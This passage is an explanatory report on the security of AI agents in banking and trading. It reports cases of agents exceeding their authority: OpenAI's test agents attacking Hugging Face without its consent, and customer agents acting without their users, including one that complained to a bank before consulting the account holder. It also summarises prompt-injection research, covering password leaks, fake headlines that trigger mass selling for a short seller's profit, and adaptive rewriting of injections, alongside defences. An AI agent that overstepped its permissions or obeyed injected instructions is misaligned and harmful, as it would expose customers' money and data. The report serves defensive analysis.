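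This test covered six older models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Llama 4. On 16 banking tasks, most of them leaked data in about 20% of attacks, and Llama 4 did so in about 40%. The type of data made a large difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 93% of requests that did not mention a password. When the attacker asked only for the password, every model except Llama 4 refused every time.

Asking for a password along with other details was more effective. GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed the password in 19% of attacks that also asked for one other item, and Llama 4 did so in 13%. When attacks asked for two other items, most of the models revealed a password at least sometimes. Whether a model withheld the password seems to have depended on how the request looked, which is a poor basis for protecting an account.

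The researchers then wrote 32 more tasks and tested GPT-4o on all 48. The attacks succeeded about 15% of the time. They worked best when the agent was retrieving account information or handling security settings, and less well when it was making a payment. Alizadeh and colleagues suggest that an injected request is more likely to succeed if it resembles the customer's task. An agent that can only look things up may therefore leak more than one that moves money, even though a bank would probably consider it safer.

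Two defences stopped every attack on GPT-4o in the original 16 tasks. One used a separate program to detect injections, and the other repeated the customer's request after each tool call. On the larger set, repeating the request was much less effective. The detector still blocked nearly all the attacks, but it also prevented the agent from finishing many ordinary tasks. Limiting the agent to the tools each task needed blocked almost as many attacks as the detector did.

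Banks can apply the same idea to their own agents by allowing them to email customers only at the address on file. Stolen details are less immediately useful than a stolen payment, but they can help a criminal steal money later. Someone who knows a customer's balance and latest purchases can sound convincing when pretending to call from the bank.

### Trading agents

An attacker can make a trading agent lose its owner's money without receiving any of it directly. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 academic designs for such agents, selected from 127 papers. They attribute the agents' unusual exposure to the combination of market speed, dependence on mixed signals, autonomous execution and feedback on the market.

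Markets move fast enough that an attacker can profit before anyone reacts. Prices can change within milliseconds, but TradingAgents, the most widely used of the 15 designs, took more than 240 seconds to reach a decision even in its fastest configuration.

The agents combine prices with company reports, news and often social media, so an attacker can choose which of these sources to target. A false news story can be enough to mislead them without any planted instruction, and a filter that looks for prompt injections would not flag it.

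With autonomous execution, the model's decision becomes an order without a person approving it, and the trade may be complete before anyone reviews it. If an agent sells enough shares, the price falls, and other agents may sell in response.

Wang and Saxena rated each published design on how well it would handle a market shock or an attack. No design could stop trading without waiting for the model. No design both recorded a news story's source and required a second source before acting on the story. Seven of the projects had released their code, and none of it enforced limits on losses or holdings independently of the model. One of the seven, ContestTrade, also ran code written by the model on the operator's own computer, so a planted headline could do the same kind of damage as a malicious GitHub issue.

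To see what harm the missing controls might allow, Wang and Saxena gave three newer models (GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash) a holding of 300 shares in a company. They showed each model an unsourced headline that the US markets regulator was investigating the company. DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time and Luna sold in 77% of cases, nearly always the whole holding.

The models reacted differently to a real hoax. In 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to post false news that briefly drove the market down. The researchers showed the models that post with "Barack Obama" changed to "the President". DeepSeek sold in 99% of cases and Gemini in 96%, while Luna nearly always held, usually saying that the report needed confirmation. When the post kept Obama's name, Gemini sold in only 28% of cases, and most of its other replies mentioned the 2013 hack or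 called the post a hoax. Gemini may therefore have remembered the event instead of judging the claim, and a new hoax would not be in its training data.

Wang and Saxena then used the decisions they had measured to simulate a market in which hundreds of agents traded the same share. After the fake headline, 200 DeepSeek agents caused a crash of at least 5% in 92% of runs, and 300 or more caused one in every run. An attacker could profit by borrowing shares and selling them before posting the headline, then buying them back at the lower price. The attacker would not have to break into any agent or receive a payment from one.

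Fixed rules outside the model prevented most of the damage. With 400 agents, freezing new orders after a sudden price drop cut the average fall from about 9.6% to 1.1%. Requiring a second source for the headline removed the headline's effect on the agents. But a common safeguard, the stop-loss, made the damage much worse. It automatically sells shares once their price has fallen by a set amount, so each wave of sales triggered the next, and the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks. Wang and Saxena recommend that agents stop trading when they reach their loss limit, instead of selling.

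These findings do not measure how safe commercial trading systems are. The ratings cover only what researchers described in their papers, so a low rating means that a paper did not describe a control, and a working product may still have it. None of the seven code releases could place an order with a broker. A bank that built on one of these designs would have to connect it to its own trading systems, which may already enforce limits on losses and order sizes.

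The simulated crashes also depend on how closely the agents resemble each other. In the main experiment, every agent took four minutes to make a decision, so their sales arrived close together. When decision times varied from one to ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in 13% of runs, down from 100%, but 600 agents still caused one in 97%. The simulated share was thinly traded, and it would take more agents to move a large company's share price. A firm that buys a trading agent can still use the review as a list of controls to ask the supplier about.

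### Controls at US banks in late 2026

Several large and mid-sized US banks were tightening controls on their own agents in November 2026 because OpenAI's test agents had broken into Hugging Face that July, according to Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026). The article relies on unnamed banking and industry sources, who said no bank had yet had such an incident. Some details come from a single source, so they may describe one bank's plans rather than common practice.

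One of the sources told Reuters that banks were limiting how long agents could keep working and how much work they could do. These limits would probably help most against an attacker who makes many small payments, since a single large transfer takes only a moment.

Banks were also restricting the credentials they give agents and the systems those credentials open. Four sources said banks were studying how to detect an agent that starts using an employee's credentials. If an agent has its own login, the bank can cancel it without locking out an employee, and investigators can tell whether the agent or an employee ordered a payment.

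They can do so only if the records are intact. In another of EFR's examples, an invoice contains hidden instructions for an agent to delete the audit logs after processing the payment. EFR suggests removing hidden text and rejecting any plan that includes deleting logs. The banks in Reuters' account were keeping activity records out of the agents' reach, which would protect the evidence even if both checks failed. Some of these barriers already existed, and the banks were testing or extending them.

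The shutdown switches were at an earlier stage, with banks reviewing ways to disconnect a faulty or hijacked agent from other systems and find any processes it had started. Many banks may have had few existing controls to work from. Wang and Saxena cite a Wolters Kluwer survey in which 72% of US banks lacked either a shutdown switch for their AI models or a procedure for reporting failures.

Switching off an agent also stops its legitimate work. One source said banks were testing backup processes for loans, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews. An attacker might benefit from shutting down a fraud-review agent if the backup let suspicious payments through unchecked. Holding those payments until a person can review them is safer, but customers will have to wait.

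A shutdown switch is also slow compared with an instant transfer. By the time someone notices the problem and decides to act, the money may have left the receiving account. A bank that lets agents make instant transfers still needs to check the amount and recipient before sending each payment.

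## Outside agents that reach accounts and portals

A bank that deploys no AI agents can still have agents using its accounts, because its customers can use their own. An outside agent reaches an organisation's systems but belongs to someone else, such as a customer, another company or a criminal. One example is Muse, a personal assistant that Meta launched in September 2026. A bank can check payments before they leave, whether they come from its own agents or outside ones. But it can't choose an outside agent's model, see what the agent has read or find out what the customer asked for.

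### Four kinds of outside agent

Delegated authority covers only certain actions and amounts, and it ends when the person who gave it withdraws it. An accountant with power of attorney has these limits in writing, but someone using an AI agent usually types a goal and leaves most of them unstated. The marketing researcher Kacy Kim says in Realtid's *Bankerna* that consumers approve goals, not every click.

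Suppose a customer asks an agent to pay an $80 electricity bill. The bank could then face any of these four cases:

| Case | What happens | Whose wishes the agent follows |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's agent stays within its instructions | It pays the electricity company $80 | The customer's |
| The customer's agent exceeds its instructions | It pays the bill, then moves $5,000 to a savings account at another bank | Nobody's, because it misjudged what the customer wanted |
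| A third party hijacks the customer's agent | It reads an email containing hidden instructions and sends $5,000 to a thief | The thief's |
| Nobody with rights to the account authorised the agent | A criminal's agent logs in with a stolen password and sends $5,000 | The criminal's |

If the customer shared a password, the first three cases look alike to the bank, because each time the same assistant logs in with the right password and orders a payment. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* explains that an agent that logs in this way has all the customer's permissions, no limits of its own and no separate activity record.

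Mondaq's *The Identity Problem* separates three questions that a login used to answer together: who acted, what they had permission to do, and whether the customer intended the result. At most, a shared password helps answer the first. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) similarly notes that a bank may see what a shopping agent spends but not what the shopper authorised.

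The bank can still judge the payment itself. Sending $5,000 to a new account is unusual, but honest customers do it too. A login from an unfamiliar device may also expose a criminal with a stolen password, but that clue becomes less useful if legitimate assistants also log in from unfamiliar devices.

An agent can also break in without anyone's password. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in the test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack in August and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in.

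Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report. If the company running the agents needed that long, a bank with only a login record may have little chance of working out who is behind an agent.

Soon after OpenAI's disclosure, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Mother Jones that ordinary people's agents could also breach banks, schools and hospitals. The Hugging Face attack is weak evidence for that because those agents, unlike a household assistant, were taking a hacking test.

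### What the banks did in October 2026

Several large US financial firms restricted outside agents within about ten days of each other. National Law Review, The Paypers and Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, a report for Axios, describe these measures:

| Firm | Action | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Announced on 13 October that outside agents could not act inside customers' accounts | Risk to customers and the bank from "rogue agents" |
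| Bank of America | Said on 14 October that it was limiting agents' access to consumer deposits | Unclear liability, and a belief that a person should approve money leaving an account |
| Citi | Stated by 16 October that outside agents may not log in to accounts or make transactions on its digital platforms | Protection of accounts and information |
| Charles Schwab | Confirmed on 16 October that it blocks unauthorised agents | Control over authentication and the customer's experience |
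| Morgan Stanley | Began blocking outside agents, according to unnamed sources | None reported |

Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, put the number of blocked attempts at roughly 10 to 20 a week. He told reporters this was "not many", because few people use agents for their finances, according to Hindustan Times' *Major US banks take steps*. Under new terms that took effect on 24 November, Wells Fargo lets customers use agents at their own risk instead of blocking agents outright.

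In a report on 22 October, Mills cited unnamed sources who said that major banks had found unapproved agents inside customers' accounts, and that some seemed to act independently of their users. Some agents had also contacted call centres. One bank executive said it was hard to tell whether an agent had a customer's permission or had gone rogue.

Reuters reported the same day that two unnamed people had confirmed the blocks. According to Gulf News, another source, in the banking industry, told Reuters that banks typically spot and block transactions by agents using customers' logins. That source sounds more confident than the executive who spoke to Mills. Both could be right, because a bank may easily recognise software by how it uses a website but still be unable to see the software's instructions.

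The Reuters source also cautioned against calling this activity unauthorised when the customer had shared the login. Mills told CBS News, in *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, that the agents were largely following their users' instructions, though without the bank's permission. As an exception, she described an agent that called a bank with a complaint before consulting the account holder. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, wrote that most of the reported activity was "in no way cyberattacks".

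Gulf News points out that neither Axios nor Reuters confirmed that any customer had lost money. Axios did not say how many accounts were affected, according to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*, and Morgan Stanley said it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms. The banks were acting mostly on what an agent with a password could do, with little public evidence of harm so far.

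### Read-only connections and limited payment permissions

Password sharing gives an agent everything the customer can do online. To take that access away, the customer generally has to change the password.

A separate, read-only connection lets the agent see information such as balances and past transactions but not move money. JPMorgan and Citi already allow this through approved companies such as Plaid, which passes account data to other firms' apps. Schwab is building its own connection using the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking AI applications to tools. IBTimes UK notes that the protocol does not itself make a connection read-only, so the protection depends on the permissions Schwab sets.

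An approved connection does not always keep the password private. Mother Jones reports that Muse can use Plaid to analyse a customer's spending. Many customers set this up by giving Plaid their bank login. Others approve the connection on the bank's own site, which is safer because Plaid doesn't receive their password.

A read-only connection would prevent a hijacked agent from sending the thief $5,000, but it would also prevent the agent from paying the electricity bill. The agent could still reveal what it had read, as the simulated banking agents that Alizadeh and colleagues tested sometimes did.

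For the same reason, limiting agents to read-only access protects a patient portal less well than a bank account. A thief who wants someone's test results only needs to read them. A hospital that wanted to let patients' agents into its portal could limit them to appointment times, or to the one document a patient had chosen to share.

A signed, limited payment permission would let an agent pay without giving it control of the whole account. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) recommends that companies offering payment agents record the type of transaction, the maximum amount, the permitted sellers and the timing. The customer's phone could then add a digital signature, a code made with a secret key that the agent does not have. With the electricity bill, this would work as follows:

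1. The customer approves one payment to the electricity company, of up to $100, before the end of the month. The phone signs those terms.
2. The agent sends the bank a payment order together with the signed permission.
3. The bank checks the signature. If anyone has changed the amount or the recipient in the permission, the check fails.
4. The bank compares the order with the terms. It pays $80 to the electricity company and refuses $5,000 to anyone.

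The bank refuses the $5,000 whether the agent misunderstood its task or read a malicious email, so it does not need to know which happened. EFR's check on refunds works the same way, except that here the customer sets the limits instead of the bank.

Card networks have adopted parts of this approach. According to Goodwin, Visa requires companies that offer payment agents to register, authenticate the user's instruction, enforce limits that match it and keep records. Meta is developing a protocol called Poppy that would let an assistant announce that it is acting for a customer. That would help a bank tell the assistant from the customer, but a hijacked assistant could make the same announcement.

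Limited permissions work less well for open-ended jobs. A customer who wants the best running shoes under $150 cannot name the shop in advance, so a hijacked agent could buy a worthless pair from the attacker. An agent that hasn't been hijacked can also make a useless purchase within its permissions. Goodwin's example is a connecting flight that meets every stated condition but leaves the passenger one hour to clear customs and recheck their bags.

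### Fraud prevention and cheap deposits

The banks' security argument is strongest for hijacked agents. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, warned in a post that one successful prompt injection could let a fraudster empty an account, according to FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts*. The institute considers models' resistance to these attacks "not nearly good enough". The tests in FinVault and by Alizadeh and colleagues support the concern, although they used simulated banks and mostly older models.

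According to National Law Review, the banks also worry that criminals could pose as helpful agents to collect passwords, or use agents to make false refund claims in bulk. The Paypers reports that regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions and think the law on authorisation and liability may need clarifying.

But banks also have a financial reason to keep agents away from deposits. The average US checking account pays 0.1% interest, and an agent could move spare cash to an account paying 3.3% to 5%. On $10,000, a customer would earn at least $330 a year instead of $10.

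JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. The Paypers cites an estimate by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo that paying 3% on all of it would cost them $47 billion a year, close to half their combined earnings. The true cost would probably be lower, because many customers would not use such an agent, and those who did would need to keep some cash available for bills. The economist was warning that banks could lose a cheap source of money for lending, but the estimate is also a rough measure of how much they gain from blocking transfers.

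Banks and technology companies have argued over shared passwords before. Bloomberg's *JPMorgan's Clampdown on Data Puts Silicon Valley Apps on Alert* described a 2019 dispute involving Cushion, a startup whose software logged in to customers' accounts and contested bank fees. Cushion had won almost $1 million in refunds. A large bank threatened to block it and urged it to use an approved data connection instead, which Cushion's founder feared would stop it from contesting fees. A safer connection can therefore also exclude a service that costs the bank money.

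A ban on transfers both prevents fraud and keeps deposits in place, so it is hard to tell how much each motive matters. The kinds of payments a bank lets agents make could provide a test. Moving savings to another account in the customer's own name is usually less risky than paying a stranger, so if a bank let agents pay new sellers but refused transfers to the customer's own savings elsewhere, fraud prevention would be a poor explanation. Even Sacks, who wants banks to support customers' agents, considers the power to move money a separate category of risk that calls for caution.

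### Who pays for an unintended payment

In the US, Regulation E governs electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a customer who gives someone the means of access to an account is "fully liable" if that person exceeds the authority they were given, until the customer tells the bank that the person no longer has permission. The rule's examples are family members and co-workers. If the rule were applied to an AI agent, the customer would bear any loss from the unwanted $5,000 transfer to savings.

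A transfer made with a stolen password, by contrast, is unauthorised, and federal law generally limits the customer's loss to $50 if they report the problem promptly. Mondaq's *The Next AI Frontier* gives a limit of up to $500 for debit cards. If a fake assistant tricks a customer into sharing a password, the customer keeps this protection. According to the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, someone who shares access because of fraud has not legally "furnished" it.

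The law is less clear when a thief hijacks a genuine assistant. The customer gave the assistant the password willingly, and the thief never obtained it. Goodwin's general view is that people who hand over their credentials are responsible for what follows, which would leave the customer with the loss. The customer could reply that the thief initiated the transfer without anyone's authority. Regulation E also defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, so a court may have to decide whether the agent's maker counts as the person who received access. Hill (2026) reports in *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* that lawyers expect such disputes to test existing consumer law.

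Chase, Wells Fargo and Citi have contract terms that treat an agent's actions as the customer's own. According to TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*, Citi's terms apply even if someone hacks the agent, but they don't cover the bank's own AI tools. Wells Fargo also expects customers to keep proof that they have withdrawn an agent's permission, Realtid reports. Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026) points out that these terms do not automatically override federal consumer protection.

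Other kinds of payment place the loss on different parties. With a credit card, the customer can dispute goods that they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed, and Goodwin notes that the seller usually bears the cost. For business payments and wire transfers, the customer is generally bound if the bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith. A customer can also bring a claim against the company that provides the agent. The result may then depend on proof of what the customer authorised, which Wagner and Mushahwar's *Who Said ‘Buy’?* identifies as the central problem in these disputes.

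EU law treats a payment as authorised only if the payer consented to it. Under the second Payment Services Directive, adopted in 2015, a bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The customer may have to bear up to €50 of the loss if someone misused a lost or stolen means of payment, and all of it if the customer was grossly negligent. A record that someone used the correct credentials does not necessarily prove that the customer consented.

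The directive has no specific rule for AI agents that exceed their instructions. A court would have to decide whether a general request to an agent counted as consent to the particular payment. If it did not, the bank could still argue that sharing the password was grossly negligent.

Many of these disputes may depend on the extra approval that the directive requires for most online payments. The approval must be tied to a specific amount and recipient, so a customer who confirms payments on their own phone has a chance to notice the $5,000 transfer. If they confirm it anyway, the bank has much stronger evidence of consent. Some small payments and payments to trusted recipients are exempt from this check.

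## How much attack success differs between industries

The earlier comparison of a bank, a coding team and a hospital assumed that 2% of attacks succeed in every industry. In published tests, success rates differ between industries, but the size of the difference varies widely. In one test, the success rate was over 50 percentage points higher for attacks on an airline's chatbot than for attacks on an online marketplace's. In another, success rates for six kinds of industrial paperwork differed by only 11 points. The largest gaps seem to come mostly from the tasks the agents had to do in each test, and the ranking of industries can change when the attacker changes method.

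### Refunds and medical records

The widest gap between industries is among customer-service agents. In *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, Zhang (2025) tested GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek v3.2 on the same 100 messages, ten for each of ten kinds of business. In each message, a customer tries to talk a company's chatbot into breaking its rules. These direct prompt injections used five techniques, such as posing as a manager, encoding the request or splitting it into harmless-looking parts. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored all the replies from 0 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and Zhang counted a 4 or 5 as a successful attack.

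About 56% of attacks succeeded against airline support and 28% against a hotel's front desk. The rates for a bank, a car dealer and an electronics shop were 13% to 17%. A housing site, a healthcare portal and a second-hand marketplace had the lowest rates, at 2% to 6%.

These figures are based on different requests in each industry. Most of the healthcare messages asked the chatbot to send a patient's records to someone else, which a model can recognise as a privacy breach in any setting. The airline messages that Zhang published as examples asked for a waived fare difference or a full refund, which airlines often grant. A fairer test would also have included messages asking the airline's chatbot for another passenger's details, or asking the healthcare portal to cancel a bill.

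The chatbots' instructions differed too. They all had to follow company policies, but the airline's chatbot never received the fare rules, so it could not check whether a waiver was allowed. It could also escalate requests for goodwill gestures up to an unspecified limit. The healthcare chatbot had no goodwill option and was explicitly told to protect privacy. Only one chatbot, for an online store, was told to refuse role changes and encoded commands.

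The chatbots in this test had no tools, and a chatbot could score 4 by agreeing to a request while admitting that it had no authority to carry it out. The 56% therefore measures how often the airline's chatbot agreed, and the share of attacks that would have produced a refund could be much lower. A check outside the model, like the one EFR proposes for refunds, could stop many of these attacks. On the other hand, Zhang recorded only the first reply, and a real customer could keep arguing after a refusal.

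Each business's score is based on ten messages, so one message that worked on every model would add 10 points, roughly the gap between the healthcare portal and the bank. The airline's lead is too large for one message to explain, but a different set of ten could still give a very different figure.

The scoring also adds some uncertainty, because the two judges scored their own replies along with the others. They agreed closely, though, on which techniques worked best. Zhang recommends checking automatic scores against a sample scored by people, and warns that the ranking applies only to these scenarios.

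Other healthcare tests show that attack success depends heavily on the scenario. Zhang's attacks on the healthcare portal, which mostly sought private records, succeeded about 4% of the time. Lee, Jun and colleagues tried to elicit bad medical advice by adding hidden instructions to patients' conversations, and succeeded 94% of the time. Because the attacks had different goals, neither figure is the success rate for healthcare as a whole.

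### Six kinds of industrial document

Tasks are easier to compare when they all face the same kinds of attack. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026) tested five kinds of attack on six document-writing tasks: product descriptions, chemical hazard summaries, maintenance orders, suppliers' quotes, quality inspections and customs forms. The attacks told the model to ignore its instructions, leave something out, insert false information, break the required format or reveal data it should have removed. A program then searched each finished document for signs that the attack had worked, so the results did not depend on a model's judgment.

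Of 3,000 attacks, 65.1% succeeded. The rate was lowest for customs forms, at 59.0%, and highest for product descriptions and quality inspections, both at 70.4%.

The kind of attack made a bigger difference. Attempts to insert false information succeeded 74% to 97% of the time, depending on the task, while commands to ignore the instructions succeeded in 48% of trials overall. The easiest task to attack also depended on the attacker's goal. Maintenance orders were the most vulnerable to false information (97%) but the least vulnerable to attacks that removed information (27%, compared with 78% for quality inspections).

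Watson and colleagues suggest that false information works so well because it looks like an ordinary correction, so the model only has to accept that a figure was wrong rather than break an obvious rule. They recommend checking documents against several sources.

The narrow range between tasks may partly reflect the choice of models. Three of the five were small open models that failed in more than 83% of trials, so their failure rates had little room to vary by task. GPT-4o failed in 55.8% of trials and Claude Sonnet (the paper gives its version as both 4.6 and 5) in 10.7%. The researchers also used invented documents, five for each task, and real paperwork is probably more varied.

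### Reading, acting and resembling the task

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports a much wider gap between simulated workplaces, but offers an explanation unrelated to industry. The test used AgentDojo, a common benchmark in which an agent does everyday jobs while reading content that contains planted instructions. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, the small model that did worst on the industrial documents. Without any defence, attacks succeeded 0% of the time on office tasks such as email and calendars, 19% on banking and 58% on Slack, a workplace chat service.

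Because a result of exactly zero could mean that the test was broken, the researchers checked what the agent had done. In one task, the user asked how many appointments they had on a certain day. A calendar entry contained instructions to forward a security code and delete the email it came from. The agent read the entry, ignored the instructions and listed the appointments. Narisetty and colleagues think that an agent asked only to read and summarise tends to do just that. In banking and chat, the agent was already sending money or posting messages, so it could carry out the attacker's action along with the user's.

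The explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The test used one weak model and eight user tasks from each workplace. In the office setting, the model could carry out only three of the six attack goals when asked directly, so the zero attack success rate there is partly due to the model's limited ability. The authors work for LaunchSafe, which makes security tools for agents, and describe the results as preliminary.

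The banking tests by Alizadeh and colleagues also had the opposite result, with reading the riskier job. They suggest that an injected request works better when it resembles the user's task, which fits both results. Sending money to a thief resembles paying a bill, and emailing someone's balance resembles looking it up. If they are right, the same bank agent could be easy to attack for one purpose and hard for another.

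*Divide and Inject* (Lee, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on seven models as they worked with email, GitHub and Slack. The attacks had the same three aims in each setting: to steal data, damage someone's reputation or delete something. Slack had the lowest success rate under all six attack methods, although it had been the easiest target in the earlier test by Narisetty and colleagues.

Whether GitHub or email was the easiest target depended on the attack method. GitHub was the easiest under five of the six methods, including an adaptive one that succeeded 51% of the time on GitHub, 32% on email and 16% on Slack. The strongest method, which splits the malicious instruction into pieces and revises them after each failure, succeeded 70% of the time on email, 59% on GitHub and 55% on Slack. It raised all three rates and narrowed the gap between the easiest and hardest settings from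 35 points to 15.

The type of work had less effect than the choice of model in two of the three tests that covered several models:

| What the test covered | Success rates across types of work | Success rates across models |
|---|---|---|
| Customer-service chatbots | 2% (marketplace) to 56% (airline) | 6.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) to 26.5% (DeepSeek v3.2) |
| Industrial documents | 59.0% (customs) to 70.4% (quality inspections and product descriptions) | 10.7% (Claude Sonnet) to 89.7% (Qwen2.5-7B) |
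| Email, GitHub and Slack, under the strongest attack | 55.0% (Slack) to 69.8% (email) | 8.6% (GPT-5.6 Luna) to 91.4% (Gemma 4 31B) |

In two of the three tests, which used the same kinds of attack throughout, a company would reduce its risk far more by changing models than by moving the agent to a different kind of work. The exception is the customer-service benchmark, where the attackers' requests varied most from one business to the next. Neither of the other two tests compared whole industries, however, and Lee and colleagues' ranking rests on only 27 combinations of task and attacker's goal in each setting.

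### How adaptive attacks change the results

Most industry comparisons so far replay fixed attack messages. An attacker who can see that a message failed will write a different one, and the results can then differ greatly from those of the original test.

In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how attack success against web-browsing agents differs between industries. They collected injections from live websites between September 2025 and September 2026, rebuilt the surrounding pages to protect people's privacy, and gave seven agents 1,024 tasks. In each task, the agent first encountered the injection in its original wording. If that failed, other models rewrote it based on what the agent had done, for up to 64 attempts in total. A separate check of the agent's answer and the simulated files and accounts determined whether the attack had worked.

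| Agent's model | Original text | After rewriting | After rewriting, when the goal was to change the answer | After rewriting, when the goal was to change files, accounts or settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 86.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |
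| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0% | 93.6% | 98.0% | 82.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9% | 95.0% | 96.9% | 90.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 97.0% | 91.4% |

The original attack texts ranked the models incorrectly and also gave the wrong success rates. GPT-5.5 looked about four times as resistant as Claude Sonnet 5, but attackers who could rewrite their text beat GPT-5.5 more than twice as often as Sonnet 5. Kimi K2 fell from joint second best to worst. If a fixed test can misrank models, it can probably misrank industries too. A low success rate in one industry may only mean that the test's author wrote poor attacks for it.

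The "original text" column covers one attempt and the next column covers up to 64, so the extra attempts alone would explain some of the rise, but not all of it. Attacks on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite succeeded in 79% of tasks within eight attempts, while eight independent attempts at the original 4% success rate would have succeeded only about 28% of the time.

The attacker's goal also had a large effect here. Every agent was harder to manipulate into changing files, accounts or settings than into giving a corrupted answer, and for Claude Sonnet 5 the difference was fivefold. An agent that only gives advice could therefore have a higher attack success rate than an agent on the same model that makes payments, even if the payment agent's failures cost far more. Chen and colleagues built the benchmark from twelve types of website, including news sites, forums, shared documents and shops, but they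 report the adaptive results only by model and goal, so the results can't be used to rank the website types.

Several of the researchers work for Perplexity, which makes an AI browser. Their paper introduces a detector for malicious pages, which blocked about 95% of the pages with the original injections. It helped much less against rewritten injections, lowering the attack success rate on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite after 64 attempts from 94% to 84%. With the detector, the agent also finished fewer ordinary tasks, 91% instead of 98%.

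Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.5 on coding work, in which an adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. They also cite a study in which adaptive attacks broke through most of twelve published defences more than 90% of the time, although the original evaluations reported attack success rates near zero for most of them.

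Controls outside the model may be more reliable. Narisetty and colleagues also tested Progent, a program that checks each tool call against rules about what the agent may do. It cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed to get around it averaged 2.6%. Under that attack, the 39-point gap between chat and banking almost disappeared, with success rates of 4.2% and 3.7%. However, Progent also reduced the share of user tasks completed under attack from 45% to 27%. The researchers tried only one handwritten design for the attack meant to get around Progent, and they warn that a stronger one might succeed.

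Differences in how persistent attackers are could make attacks succeed more often in some industries than in others, even if the agents were equally easy to attack. A thief who might steal $50,000 from a bank has good reason to make a hundred attempts, while a hotel guest who wants a free upgrade may give up after two. The bank's agent would then fail more often over a year. A bank therefore needs to know the success rate after many attempts, while the rate after the first few is more useful to a hotel.

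### The claim that finance is hit hardest

Counts of real incidents avoid the problems of simulated attacks but have other problems. In TechRadar's *AI agents are creating a major security blind spot in financial services*, the chief executive of Teleport, which sells software that controls access to companies' systems, claims that finance has more AI-related security incidents than any other sector, including healthcare, manufacturing and government. The article is an opinion piece that describes no sample and does not define an AI-related security incident.

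The claim appears to come from Teleport's *The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026), for which Eleven Market Research questioned 205 security and technology managers. They were surveyed in December 2025 and worked at organisations with 500 to 10,000 employees, according to InfoQ's *Teleport Report Finds Over-Privileged AI Systems Linked to Fourfold Rise* (2026). Of these managers, 35% confirmed an AI-related incident and another 24% suspected one but could not prove it. Teleport's breakdown by industry gives 84% for financial services and 79% for companies that sell software as an online service. These figures probably include suspected incidents, since both are far above the 35% who confirmed one.

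A sample of 205 people leaves few in each industry. If 30 of them worked in finance, for example, and 25 reported an incident, the true rate for similar firms could plausibly be anywhere from about 66% to 93%. Chance could then easily explain why the rate in finance was five points higher than in online software companies.

The survey also covered much more than attacks on agents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates*, Teleport's definition of AI in infrastructure included automated compliance work, incident detection tools and communication between machines. The main risks in the survey included AI systems applying the wrong settings. A respondent whose AI tool had caused an outage that way could reasonably have reported an AI-related incident, even though no attacker was involved.

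Teleport's main finding was that the incident rate was 76% among companies whose AI systems had too much access and 17% among those that enforced least privilege. Teleport says this difference in permissions predicted incidents better than industry did. That is consistent with the case for looking at an agent's authority before its industry, but Teleport sells access controls and has a commercial interest in the result. Companies that give AI broad access may also use it for more jobs, which would produce more incidents even if permissions made no difference.

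In a second survey, FusionAuth, which sells login software, found that 65% of its respondents had a confirmed incident involving AI and identity in the past year, according to *Report Connects AI Security Confidence, Likelihood of Breach*. Another 23% reported a near miss. FusionAuth's confirmed rate is almost twice Teleport's, although its definition sounds narrower. Because the two companies asked different people different questions, the gap suggests how much sample and wording can affect a result, and is not evidence that incidents nearly doubled. When surveys differ by 30 points, a five-point difference between industries is hard to take seriously.

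Surveys like these count companies that had an incident, and a company with more agents has more chances to have one. If every agent had a 3% chance of an incident each year, a bank with 50 agents would have a 78% chance of at least one, and a manufacturer with five would have a 14% chance. The bank would look more than five times as vulnerable even though its agents were no easier to attack. Teleport's chief executive points out that financial firms are often the first to adopt new technology, so having more agents could account for part of their high rate.

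Both surveys also found more incidents at organisations that felt confident or well prepared. Overconfidence may explain this, but organisations that monitor their systems closely also detect incidents that others miss.

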